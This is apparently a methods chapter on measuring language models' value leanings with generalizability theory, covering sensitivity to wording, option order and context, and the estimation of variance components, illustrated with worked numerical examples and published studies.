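A few wordings can represent a larger set only if they are exchangeable, meaning that the researcher would accept any of them in place of any other and has no reason to expect a particular one to push the answers up or down. At a minimum, they must share the same task, answer format and scoring. Tests with correct answers allow a further check. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied typos, added spaces, paraphrases and other changes to well-known benchmarks. They counted a change as preserving the meaning if it left the correct answer unchanged and removed no information needed to find it.

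Questions about values have no correct answer to check paraphrases against, so people have to read the paraphrases to see whether the meaning has changed. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, read all their English paraphrases and removed three of the 657 on controversial topics. In one pair, the first question asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the second asked whether it had a responsibility to offer one. Someone could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second.

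People also change some of their answers when a question is rephrased, so perfect agreement is the wrong standard for models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* used GPT-5 to rephrase the items of its sexism, racism and morality scales, and two researchers corrected its wording. The study then gave both versions to 150 people in the United States. Most of the 17 models kept their answers about as often as the people did. The clearest exceptions were the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which fell below the human range on the racism scale in all five runs.

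Paraphrases written by a language model can be a weak test of sensitivity to wording. Romanou and colleagues measured how much accuracy each model lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over six benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 percentage points to typos and similar changes but only 0.4 to paraphrases by GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points to extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the edges of the prompt, and none to paraphrases. GPT-5, however, lost 5.7 points to paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewriting may standardize the language and make it less diverse, or that models may handle model-written text better.

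Machine-made paraphrases are tidier and less varied than the ways people ask things. A researcher who uses only these should treat the resulting variation in answers as a lower bound on the model's sensitivity to wording. A paraphrase that changes the meaning can inflate the variation instead, so the researcher should read them all. A better set would include wordings from several people, with their typos left in.

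Each variant should also be sampled more than once. Romanou and colleagues estimated that changes to the prompt accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's performance, but they ran each prompt only once. As they point out, their estimate therefore includes any variation they would have seen by repeating the same prompt.

Counting inconsistent items can also mislead. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put World Values Survey questions to a model in eight wordings and got inconsistent answers on 56.3% of them. That figure overstates the disagreement, because on 68.1% of the questions at least six of the eight wordings led to the majority answer, and on 95.5% more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. The share of items with any disagreement can only rise as a researcher adds wordings, so researchers should not compare it across studies that use different numbers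 of wordings. A variance component for prompts does not grow in this way.

### Option order and labels

The two orders of "freedom" and "equality" are not exchangeable in the sense above, because we have a specific reason to expect each order to favour a different answer. Using both orders equally often and averaging the results corrects for this.

On the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a share of 70% is 0.85 and a share of 40% is −0.41. If position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both orders, that shift is half the distance between the two values, or 0.63, and the leaning without it is their midpoint, 0.22. This corresponds to a share of 55.5%, close to the plain average of 55%. The researcher should still report both orders, because an average of 50% can come from a model that always picks the first option or from one that is evenly split in either order.

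Reversing a rating scale has large effects on some models. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale when the options were reversed, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism scale. Picking at random from five options would preserve 20%. The paper sets the expected consistency close to 1, which is too strict for answers sampled at each model's default temperature. But sampling alone cannot explain changes this large, because most models kept at least 75% of their answers when the only change was replacing a colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark.

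In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the scale moved the average answers of simulated survey respondents by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. Every subgroup scored higher with the original order, as one would expect if the models favoured options near the end of the list. To correct for this, the study flipped the scale for half of the samples and converted those answers back before averaging.

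Labels such as A and B can bias a model's choices separately from position. *GYROval* reviews a test on 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four letters. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C. Most of the bias came from the letters rather than their positions. When a question has two answers and "A" always comes first, swapping the answer texts balances letter and position together, which is enough to estimate the model's leaning. To find out whether letter or position causes the bias, a researcher needs four versions, so that each answer appears with each letter in each position.

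The choice of labels can change a study's conclusions. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) tested whether one small open model's answers to a pair of yes-or-no questions disagreed equally often whichever question came first. Changing which label stood for "yes" changed the test result for several question pairs.

*GYROval* kept the option order fixed. An automatic check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of them that option came second. A model that tended to pick the second option regardless of its content would therefore look secular and emancipative. An early pilot found no substantial order effects, but its records no longer show how many items or models it covered.

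### Building the context facet

Contexts vary in more ways than wordings do, and some of them change several things at once.

| Context | How to vary it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Ask each item in a new conversation, then all items in one, in several random orders | Earlier answers influence later ones |
| Preceding topic | Hold a conversation about something unrelated, then ask the item | Longer conversations may have larger effects |
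| System prompt | Use several from realistic products, and none | It can change how the model reacts to other conditions |
| Persona | Assign several, and none | The result may describe the persona |
| Language | Translate the same items | The translation may change the question |
| Agent software | Put the same items through each program | The program may drop or rewrite part of the item |

A questionnaire looks more reliable when all its items share one conversation. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality inventory, usually at temperature 0, both with a new conversation for each item and with all the items in one conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer under all three orders of the options on 12% of the items with separate conversations and 59% with a shared one. Sandhan and colleagues attribute such gains to the model using its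 earlier answers as examples. But the shared conversation also shifted the personality profiles, most strongly for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B depended on the order of the questions.

Answers given in a shared conversation are not separate pieces of evidence, because an unusual early answer can affect every later one. Sharing the conversation brings back the memory that Mr. Brown's interviewer had to erase. The researcher therefore has to repeat the whole conversation, and the number of repetitions is the number of conversations, however many items each contains.

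Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how much one answer influences the next in 22 open models. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and recorded the probability of "Yes" on a second question about the same thing. Changing the inserted word moved this probability by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. A "Yes" usually made the next "Yes" more likely in some models and less likely in others.

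In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the system prompt changed how the first answer affected the second. The first answer pulled the second in the same direction for 12% of question pairs when the prompt asked the model to answer as a survey respondent, and for 81% under an ordinary assistant prompt. A study that varied the question order under one prompt and the prompt under one order could miss this interaction completely, so researchers should test combinations of the contexts they most suspect of interacting. The models had not chosen the inserted answers themselves, and Armstrong notes that a model's own answers may have different effects.

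Question order affects people's answers too. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of respondents rated Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked the same question about Al Gore first.

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) has a good design for separating the effect of question order from sampling noise. Google's Gemini answered a 36-item questionnaire as 1,144 different people, three times in the standard order and once in a random order for each person. The three standard runs show how much the results vary when the order stays the same. Random order raised the averages on the five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30 points.

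### Conversation topics, wordings and languages

Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about how stable models' values are. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, had 21 models hold short conversations about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess and then answer a 40-item values questionnaire. They asked each item separately after the same conversation so that the answers could not affect one another. In one part the models played Tolkien characters or real people, and in another they had no persona.

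Kovač and colleagues calculated two kinds of stability, both as correlations between topics. Rank-order stability compares how the characters rank on a value, so the characters are the objects of measurement. Ipsative stability compares how one respondent ranks the ten values, so the values are the objects. The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 with the Tolkien characters, compared with 0.66 in one study that followed people from age 20 to 28. Without a persona, the same model's ipsative stability was 0.84, but several other models were below 0.2.

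As the conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, Mixtral's rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15 while its ipsative stability held steady. The characters were drifting towards the same profile, which was reproducible but no longer very useful for distinguishing Gandalf from the other characters. The correlations also include ordinary sampling noise, and measuring it would require comparing two conversations on the same topic.

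Moore and colleagues were more optimistic. They asked large models over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared the answers across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages. The models were about as consistent as 165 human participants, but they were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. These results are compatible with Kovač and colleagues' findings, because rewording a question in an otherwise empty conversation is a much milder change than having the model play a wizard and chat about chess. Moore and colleagues also left out small models, some of which were among the least stable in the other study.

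Language had little effect in *GYROval*. Eleven models answered the same scenarios in English and Russian, and their scores differed between the two languages by about 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.90 on one axis and 0.79 on the other. With only eleven models, several of which had similar scores, even small differences could change some of the rankings.

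### Models inside other software

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, a program that breaks up a task, calls the model several times and combines the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. Two scaffolds lowered the overall rate of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points each. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

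Much of the map-reduce effect may come from a change in the question. The software dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the parts it sent out, so the copies answered open-ended questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on three of five benchmarks. By the definitions used here, this scaffold changed the instrument as well as the context. A researcher would discover this only by reading the text sent to the model.

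Averages also hid opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate of safe answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

Gringras then asked how well an overall safety score would rank the models under other scaffolds and benchmarks. The analysis treated models as the objects of measurement and scaffolds and benchmarks as random facets. It covered five models, because a sixth lacked usable sycophancy data. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is so wide that the ranking could be useless or very good, as one might expect with only five models. The estimate also depended heavily on which data were included. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0 with no exclusions.

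The interaction between models and benchmarks made up 58.8% of the variance, so a model that did well on one benchmark often did less well on another. Gringras projected a coefficient of 0.51 for a study with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. Nearly all of the gain would come from the added benchmarks, since tripling their number alone would raise the coefficient from 0.25 to 0.50 if the interaction were the only source of error.

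The separate benchmark scores can be reliable even if the coefficient here is low. Bias and sycophancy may be different things, in which case no overall ranking exists. Someone who cares only about these four benchmarks can treat them as fixed instead.

### Error to average over, or a condition to name

A model might recommend the independent-minded option 90% of the time when it advises a user, but choose it only 30% of the time when it acts on the user's behalf. One could call this model unreliable, because if the claim is that it values independence, these are two measurements of the same quantity and they differ widely. An auditor who doesn't know where the model will be used has good reason to take this view, average over the roles and report a large error.

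The model may instead have a disposition that depends on its role. Many people would advise a friend to quit a bad job but wouldn't send the resignation letter for them, and we wouldn't call them inconsistent. The 60% average doesn't describe the model as an adviser or as an agent, and a company building an agent needs the agent rate, which is 30%.

The appropriate reading depends partly on the claim. It makes sense to average over conditions that nobody chooses and readers cannot know in advance, such as the topic of an earlier chat or the order of the options. A company chooses the system prompt, role, language and scaffold, so a claim about its product should name them. Kovač and colleagues make a similar distinction for personas, whose values should change with the character but not with the topic of conversation. They add that an assistant may need to keep its values even when a user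 assigns it a persona, to prevent misuse. Moore and colleagues also do not treat consistency as always desirable. For safety, averaging is risky even over conditions that nobody chose, because a good average can hide one context in which the model behaves badly.

But the second reading needs evidence, or any erratic model could be excused as sensitive to its role. The difference between roles should recur with new draws, new descriptions of the roles and new items. If the model is cautious as an agent in one set of scenarios and bold as an agent in the next, its role does not explain how cautious it is.

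*GYROval* offers partial evidence on the effect of context. The twenty models it tested chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57% of the time when acting as an agent. For individual models, the gap between the highest and lowest of four roles ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. But each role had its own set of only 28 scenarios per axis, so even a model that ignored its role would show a gap of roughly 0.18 by chance. Chance could therefore explain many of the smaller gaps, though 0.50 is far too large.

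The study also shuffled scenarios between roles to estimate how closely the models' rankings in different roles would agree if role had no effect. The average correlation after shuffling was 0.80 on the emancipative axis and 0.56 on the secular one. The actual correlations were 0.65 and 0.35, so role did change the ranking. To show that a particular model has a stable profile across roles, a researcher would have to put the same scenarios in all four roles, with several wordings of each.

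## Estimating how much variation each source contributes

Wording, context and the choice of items can all change a result. A G-study estimates one variance component for each source, so a researcher can see which matters most before deciding what to repeat. The simplest useful G-study of a single model has several items, several prompt variants and several draws.

Suppose the freedom question becomes one of 20 items, each of which sets freedom against another value, such as equality, safety or tradition. The researcher writes five prompt variants and puts every item into every variant, which makes 100 combinations, or cells. The model answers each cell 10 times, always in a new conversation, for a total of 1,000 answers. An answer scores 1 if it favours freedom and 0 if it favours the other value. Items and variants are crossed and draws are nested in cells, so each score breaks up as

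$$X_{ivd} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_v + \nu_{iv} + \nu_{d:iv}$$

### From mean squares to components

The calculation starts from four mean squares. The first three are variances among averages, multiplied by the number of answers behind each average.

| Mean square | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Item, $MS_i$ | Variance of the 20 item averages, times 50 | 4.5 |
| Prompt, $MS_v$ | Variance of the 5 variant averages, times 200 | 2.5 |
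| Item by prompt, $MS_{iv}$ | Subtract the item and variant effects from the 100 cell averages, sum the squares of what is left, divide by 19 × 4, multiply by 10 | 0.50 |
| Draws, $MS_d$ | Average variance among the 10 answers in a cell | 0.10 |

The 20 item averages have a variance of 4.5/50, or 0.09, but that is not yet the item component. Each average comes from only five wordings and 50 answers, so part of the 0.09 is error. The expected mean squares show how much of each source goes into each mean square:

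$$\begin{aligned}
E[MS_i] &= \sigma^2_d + n_d\,\sigma^2_{iv} + n_v n_d\,\sigma^2_i \\
E[MS_v] &= \sigma^2_d + n_d\,\sigma^2_{iv} + n_i n_d\,\sigma^2_v \\
E[MS_{iv}] &= \sigma^2_d + n_d\,\sigma^2_{iv} \\
E[MS_d] &= \sigma^2_d
\end{aligned}$$

Here $n_i = 20$, $n_v = 5$ and $n_d = 10$. Putting the observed values on the left and solving from the bottom up gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat\sigma^2_d &= 0.10 \\
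\hat\sigma^2_{iv} &= (0.50 - 0.10)/10 = 0.04 \\
\hat\sigma^2_v &= (2.5 - 0.50)/200 = 0.01 \\
\hat\sigma^2_i &= (4.5 - 0.50)/50 = 0.08
\end{aligned}$$

The components add up to 0.23, the variance of a single answer. For answers scored 0 or 1, this fits an average of 64% in favour of freedom, since $0.64 \times 0.36 = 0.23$. Square roots make the components easier to read, because they are in the same units as the rates themselves:

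| Source | Component | Share of total | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.08 | 35% | 28 percentage points |
| Prompt | 0.01 | 4% | 10 points |
| Item by prompt | 0.04 | 17% | 20 points |
| Draws | 0.10 | 43% | – |

The item component describes how much the model's leaning differs from item to item. The model's long-run rates spread around 64% with a standard deviation of 28 points, so it strongly favours freedom on some items and favours the other value on others. The prompt component describes how a prompt's wording shifts the rates on all items together, which changes the overall rate but not the order of the items.

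People most often overlook the item-by-prompt component. Suppose one wording produces 70% for freedom over equality and 40% for freedom over safety, while another produces 50% and 60%. Both wordings average 55%, but the order of the two items is reversed. In the worked example, this component is four times as large as the prompt component. A researcher who checked only that the overall average stayed the same would conclude that wording hardly matters, and would then publish a ranking of values that depends heavily on it. Even with unlimited draws, profiles from two different wordings would correlate at only $0.08/(0.08+0.04)$, or 0.67.

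The draw component is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the 100 cells. Its value of 0.10 means that two answers from the same cell agree 80% of the time on average. This component is the largest of the four but the easiest to reduce by averaging, which matters when the researcher uses these numbers to plan a larger study.

### Adding context

The researcher may also want to put every item and variant into several contexts, such as an empty one, a customer-service system prompt and a tutoring system prompt. The score equation then has four new terms:

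$$X_{ivcd} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_v + \nu_c + \nu_{iv} + \nu_{ic} + \nu_{vc} + \nu_{ivc} + \nu_{d:ivc}$$

| New component | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| Context | Some contexts raise the rate of "freedom" on all items |
| Item by context | The model's profile of values changes with the context |
| Prompt by context | A wording that favours freedom in one context does not in another |
| Item by prompt by context | The effect of a wording on a particular item depends on the context |

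The method of solution is the same. To isolate the item component, start with the item mean square, subtract the two mean squares that combine item with one other facet, add back the three-way mean square (which the subtraction has removed twice), and divide:

$$\hat\sigma^2_i = \frac{MS_i - MS_{iv} - MS_{ic} + MS_{ivc}}{n_v n_c n_d}$$

Each additional crossed facet roughly doubles the number of variance components. Lin (2026) had to estimate 31 in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, which used 11 open models to rate 189 clinical interviews, with five instructions, three answer formats and two versions of each transcript. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in total scores, the interaction between model and answer format for another 15.8%, and stable differences between the people interviewed for only 10.5%. A study with one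 answer format would have included that 15.8% in the differences between models.

### Terms that merge

The same thing happens in any design with too few conditions, and the component values from the example show how much difference it makes.

| Design | What merges | What the researcher would find |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per cell | Item by prompt with draws | 0.14 for the two together |
| One prompt variant | Item with item by prompt | An item component of 0.12 instead of 0.08 |
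| One item | Prompt with item by prompt | A prompt component of 0.05 instead of 0.01 |
| Separate paraphrases for each item | Prompt with item by prompt | 0.05 for the two together |
| One variant and one draw | Everything except prompt | 0.22, with no way to divide it |

With only one variant, the prompt effect becomes part of the average and cannot be estimated as variance. The original study of 20 items and five variants has the same problem with context, because it used only an empty context. Its item component of 0.08 therefore combines item variance with item-by-context variance, and the data cannot show whether the split is 0.07 and 0.01 or 0.01 and 0.07.

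Software may not make this merging obvious. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) solves exactly the four equations above. It calls the first facet "subject" and the second "item", so in a study of one model, the items go in the subject column and the prompt variants in the item column. If each cell has only one answer, the function returns zero for the draw component and reports the merged 0.14 as the interaction. A user who reads only these numbers would conclude that the model never changes its answer to the same prompt and is very sensitive to wording. The function flags the draw component as unidentifiable, but it marks the interaction as identifiable.

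A statistical model with too few terms merges sources of variation that the design could separate. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit of which brands language models recommend, gives a formula for the generalizability coefficient with separate components for prompts and for their interactions with iterations and with language models. However, it reports components from a fit with only one random effect, for each combination of language model and prompt. That fit can separate variation between repeated draws from the rest, but it cannot show whether the rest comes from the language model, the prompt or their interaction.

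Prompt variants built from interchangeable parts are not independent of each other. Six openings combined with six closings make 36 prompts, but each opening appears in six of them. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* used a six-by-six design of this kind. Treating its 36 prompt conditions as unrelated gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.629, while the correct analysis gave 0.257.

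### Three ways to estimate the components

Analysis of variance is the method used so far. It sets the observed mean squares equal to their expected values and solves for the variance components, so it doesn't assume that the effects are normally distributed. Lin and *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* both used it. It works well when every cell has the same number of answers but becomes awkward otherwise.

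*Restricted maximum likelihood*, or REML, estimates the variance components as the values that make the data most probable, usually assuming that the effects are normally distributed. "Restricted" refers to a correction for having estimated the overall average from the same data. Ordinary maximum likelihood lacks this correction and tends to underestimate variances, much as dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ does. When the design is balanced and no estimate is negative, REML gives the same components as analysis of variance, so it would also give 0.08, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10 in the example. Its advantage is that it can handle uneven data.

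*Bayesian estimation* starts with a prior distribution for each component, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The posterior gives a range of plausible values for every component and for anything calculated from them, including reliability coefficients. *Knowledge without Wisdom* estimated 15 components this way and checked them with REML, which gave similar values and a consistent ordering. The prior has little influence on a component that can be estimated precisely from the data, such as draws here, but it can have a lot of influence on one estimated from five prompts.

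For a balanced study, I would use analysis of variance first, because anyone can check it by hand, and then fit a Bayesian model to estimate the uncertainty. The choice of method matters much less than the number of conditions.

### Negative estimates

An estimated variance can be negative, even though a true variance cannot. If the prompt mean square had been 0.30 instead of 2.5, the estimated prompt component would have been $(0.30 - 0.50)/200$, or −0.001. Negative estimates are common when the true component is small. With five variants and no true prompt effect, the estimate would be negative nearly 60% of the time.

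*On Jones et al.’s method for extending Bland-Altman plots*, which deals with doctors measuring the same patients, gives a second possible cause. The statistical model behind the equations may be wrong because scores that share a condition are negatively correlated. A value survey that asks for a ranking would have this problem. If the language model ranks all 20 items from 1 to 20, raising one item pushes others down, and the average rank is always 10.5, whatever the wording. The prompt mean square is then zero, and the estimated prompt component is negative whenever the ranking varies with the wording or the draw. The remedy is to drop the prompt term, which has no meaning for rankings, and look at the interaction instead.

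Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero. Lin kept the negative values while solving for the other components and changed them to zero only at the end, which is sensible because changing them earlier would distort the components that depend on them. Anyone who plans to combine studies should also record the original value. *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Continuous Phenotypes in the ABCD Study®* explains that in twin research, when the true component is zero, positive and negative estimates cancel out across studies, but replacing the negative ones with zero leaves an average above zero. A reported zero also does not prove that wording has no effect, since it may come from a study with only three prompts.

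### How little five wordings can show

The precision of a component depends mostly on how many conditions of that facet the study has. Li (2023), in *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability*, gives the traditional formula for the standard error of a component:

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum \frac{2\,(f \cdot MS)^2}{df + 2}}$$

The sum runs over the mean squares used to calculate the component, $f$ is the number that multiplies each one (1/200 for the prompt component), and $df$ is its degrees of freedom, which are 19 for items, 4 for prompts, 76 for the interaction and 900 for draws. The results for the example are:

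| Source | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.080 | 0.028 |
| Prompt | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Item by prompt | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| Draws | 0.100 | 0.005 |

Even this understates the uncertainty in the prompt component, because estimates based on so few conditions are badly skewed. If prompt effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval based on the chi-squared distribution runs from about 0.002 to 0.10 with five wordings. A typical change of wording could therefore shift the overall rate by as little as 4 percentage points or as much as 32. With three wordings and the same mean squares, the upper limit would be 0.49, which is above the maximum possible variance for answers scored 0 or 1, so the data would not limit how large the effect of wording could be. With 20 wordings, the interval would shrink to between 0.005 and 0.024. Increasing the draws from 10 per cell to 1,000 would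 barely change any of these intervals, because the number of wordings would stay the same.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* shows the problem in real data. It measured how far models' ratings of school lessons were from the pupils' actual learning gains, using 16 models and over 100,000 ratings but only three prompting strategies. The estimated share of variance in that gap due to prompts had a median of 0.02 and an interval from 0 to 0.58. The median alone would suggest that prompts are unimportant, but the data are also consistent with prompts being the largest source of variance.

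Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random*, simulated the same situation in ecology, with plants growing on two to eight mountains. Many estimates of the variance between mountains were exactly zero although the true variance was not, especially when there were fewer mountains. Discarding the zeros made the estimates worse, because the remaining ones were too high on average. They conclude that variance estimates become reasonably stable with five or more levels (here, mountains), and they encourage researchers to plan for at least eight. They also mention rules of thumb of 10 to 20 levels in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. Given the intervals above, the higher figures look more realistic for estimating the size of the prompt effect.

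Simulations can also make researchers overconfident in these estimates. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* simulated 200 studies, each with 210 responses and three phrasings of the scoring instructions, and found that the estimates of the phrasing component were correct on average. But a researcher has only one study, and its estimate could be far from that average.

### Uneven and missing cells

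Some cells usually end up with fewer than 10 answers because models refuse, give answers that software cannot read, or run into time limits. Small differences in the counts do little harm to the estimates. The AIMS Foundations code handles unequal counts by replacing $n_d$ with the harmonic mean of the cell counts, which gives more weight to small cells because their averages are the noisiest. If half of the cells had 10 answers and half had 2, the harmonic mean would be 3.3, while the ordinary average would be 6.

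An empty cell is a bigger problem because the same code stops with an error, and the researcher has to drop a whole item or variant, as Gringras dropped a whole model, or choose another method. REML and Bayesian methods can keep the remaining data, but they assume that whether an answer is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. This is plausible when the answer is missing because of a time limit, but not when the model refused. A refusal to choose between freedom and safety in a question about terrorism is evidence about the model's disposition, and leaving it out would make the model look more settled than it is. It is better to count refusals as a separate outcome and run a second G-study on the refusal rate.

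### What to resample in a bootstrap

A bootstrap gives an interval for each component without a formula for its standard error. The researcher draws a new data set at random from the original one, with replacement, recalculates the components, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results for each component serves as its interval. The interval's meaning depends on what the researcher resamples. Resampling the answers inside each cell shows how much the results would vary if the same items and wordings were used again. To allow for new items, the researcher has to resample whole items, along with all their answers.

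Li compared several versions of the bootstrap on simulated tests in which 100 people answered 20 questions. For right-or-wrong answers, the traditional formula gave an estimated standard error for the question component that was more than twice what it should have been. The bootstrap worked for all types of data, but only when Li resampled different units for each component: people for the person component, both people and questions for the question component, and questions for the interaction. Resampling only people made the estimated standard error of the question component less than half of what it should have been.

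The AIMS Foundations function resamples only "subjects", which are the items in a study of one model. Its interval for the prompt component therefore treats the five wordings as if they were the only ones. Resampling the wordings as well does not fully solve this, because five wordings drawn with replacement include only 3.4 different ones on average, and the variance among the five draws is about a fifth too low.

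### Probabilities and log-odds

For answers scored 0 or 1, the draw variance is $p(1-p)$, so it is not a separate property of the model. A model that moves from 50% to 95% on an item cuts its draw variance from 0.25 to 0.05 on the way. The other components also depend on where the rates are. Suppose a new wording adds 1 to the log-odds of "freedom" on two items:

| | First wording | Second wording | Change in log-odds | Change in rate |
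|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 50% | 73% | 1 | 23 points |
| Item B | 95% | 98% | 1 | 3 points |

Both scales describe the wording's effect correctly. On the log-odds scale, the effect is the same for both items, so there is no interaction. On the probability scale, most of the effect is on item A, so part of it counts as item-by-prompt variance.

The shares of variance also change. The next table assumes no prompt effects and that a model's log-odds of "freedom" are normally distributed across items with a standard deviation of 2. A logistic model treats each answer as a hidden continuous leaning plus random noise with a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. Researchers often use this variance as the draw variance on the log-odds scale.

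| Average rate of "freedom" | Item variance (probability) | Draw variance (probability) | Item share (probability) | Item share (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.099 | 0.151 | 39% | 55% |
| 87% | 0.035 | 0.078 | 31% | 55% |

Moving the average from 50% to 87% cuts the item variance on the probability scale by almost two thirds, although the items are just as spread out in log-odds. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter leaves the 3.29 out of its log-odds version of reliability, and by that definition the item share would be 100% in both rows. A claim such as "items account for 39% of the variance" therefore needs to state the scale. Geneticists have the same difficulty with heritability, which is also a share of variance. *Model based heritability scores for high-throughput sequencing data* notes that the usual interpretation of heritability is not straightforward in non-linear models.

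Whether to use probabilities or log-odds should depend on the claim. A company that wants to know how often its product will side with freedom needs probabilities, since a change from 95% to 98% will affect few conversations. A researcher who asks whether a wording has the same effect on strongly and weakly held values should use log-odds. They can estimate these by fitting a logistic model with random effects rather than calculating them separately for each cell, because a cell with 10 identical answers has an observed log-odds of plus or minus infinity. The model avoids this problem by using information from other cells, so its results for such cells depend on the assumed normal distribution of the random effects.

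### Rating scales

The simplest way to handle ratings from 1 to 5 is to treat them as ordinary numbers and run the same analysis. According to the Stanford chapter, this is usually defensible when a scale has at least five categories with roughly even spacing. However, this approach assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and it doesn't separate the model's evaluation of an item from its tendency to use particular numbers.

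The alternative is a graded-response model. It gives each cell a hidden leaning $\eta$, made up of item, prompt and interaction effects as before, and places ordered thresholds $\tau_k$ along the scale. The probability of a rating of at least $k$ is

$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta - \tau_k)}}, \qquad k = 2, \dots, 5$$

Suppose the leaning is 1 and the thresholds are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2. The language model gives a 5 in 27% of draws and a 4 in 35%, and its average rating is 3.7. If another wording makes it less likely to use the top of the scale, the highest threshold might move to 3. It would then give a 5 in 12% of draws and a 4 in 50%, and the average would fall to 3.6. Ordinary analysis of variance would count this fall as a change in the language model's rating of the value, whereas the graded-response model can attribute it to the threshold and leave the leaning at 1.

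Doing this requires letting the thresholds differ between wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes a version by Choi and colleagues that gives every prompt variant its own item parameters. But a wording that raised all the thresholds by the same amount would have the same effect as one that lowered every leaning, so researchers can't distinguish the two from any data and have to fix one by assumption. Locating the thresholds also requires enough answers in each category, and many language models hardly ever use some of the numbers on a scale.

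### The same answers scored in two ways

The largest shares can even change places when the researcher scores the same answers differently. In Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 12 models suggested uses for a plastic bottle. Each model answered 10 prompts 100 times. Software scored the ideas in each response for originality on a scale from 1 to 5, and also counted them, a measure that psychologists call fluency. REML gave these shares of variance:

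| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model by prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated draws | 11% | 34% |

(The model-by-prompt share for fluency is what remains after subtracting the other three.) The prompt matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how the responses are scored. Haase and colleagues point out that their prompts asked for original ideas and did not address the number of ideas, which probably explains much of the difference. Results for dispositions also depend on scoring. Measuring which value a model chooses and measuring how confidently it argues for that value require separate G-studies, even if both use the same responses.

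When only one model is considered, the prompt and model-by-prompt components combine into one, and there is no variance between models. On average, prompts account for 82% of the variance in a single model's originality and 31% of the variance in its fluency. The effect of prompts varies widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second for originality on every prompt, while Grok 4.1 ranked first when told that it was the most creative person on the planet and as low as eleventh on other prompts.

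Most of the prompt variance in originality (the 36%) came from instructions that asked for something different, such as avoiding generic ideas, so the figure doesn't measure sensitivity to wording in the sense used here. Only four of the ten prompts were minor changes to the basic instruction, such as a paraphrase or added typos, and these scored about the same as the original. With only these minor changes, the prompt component would have been much smaller.

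Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for this share, but their bootstrap resampled responses only within each combination of model and prompt. The interval therefore reflects only the uncertainty from drawing new responses from the same 12 models to the same 10 prompts. If we treat the prompts as a sample from a larger set with normally distributed effects, and hold the other variance components fixed, the interval for the prompt share widens to about 21% to 66%.

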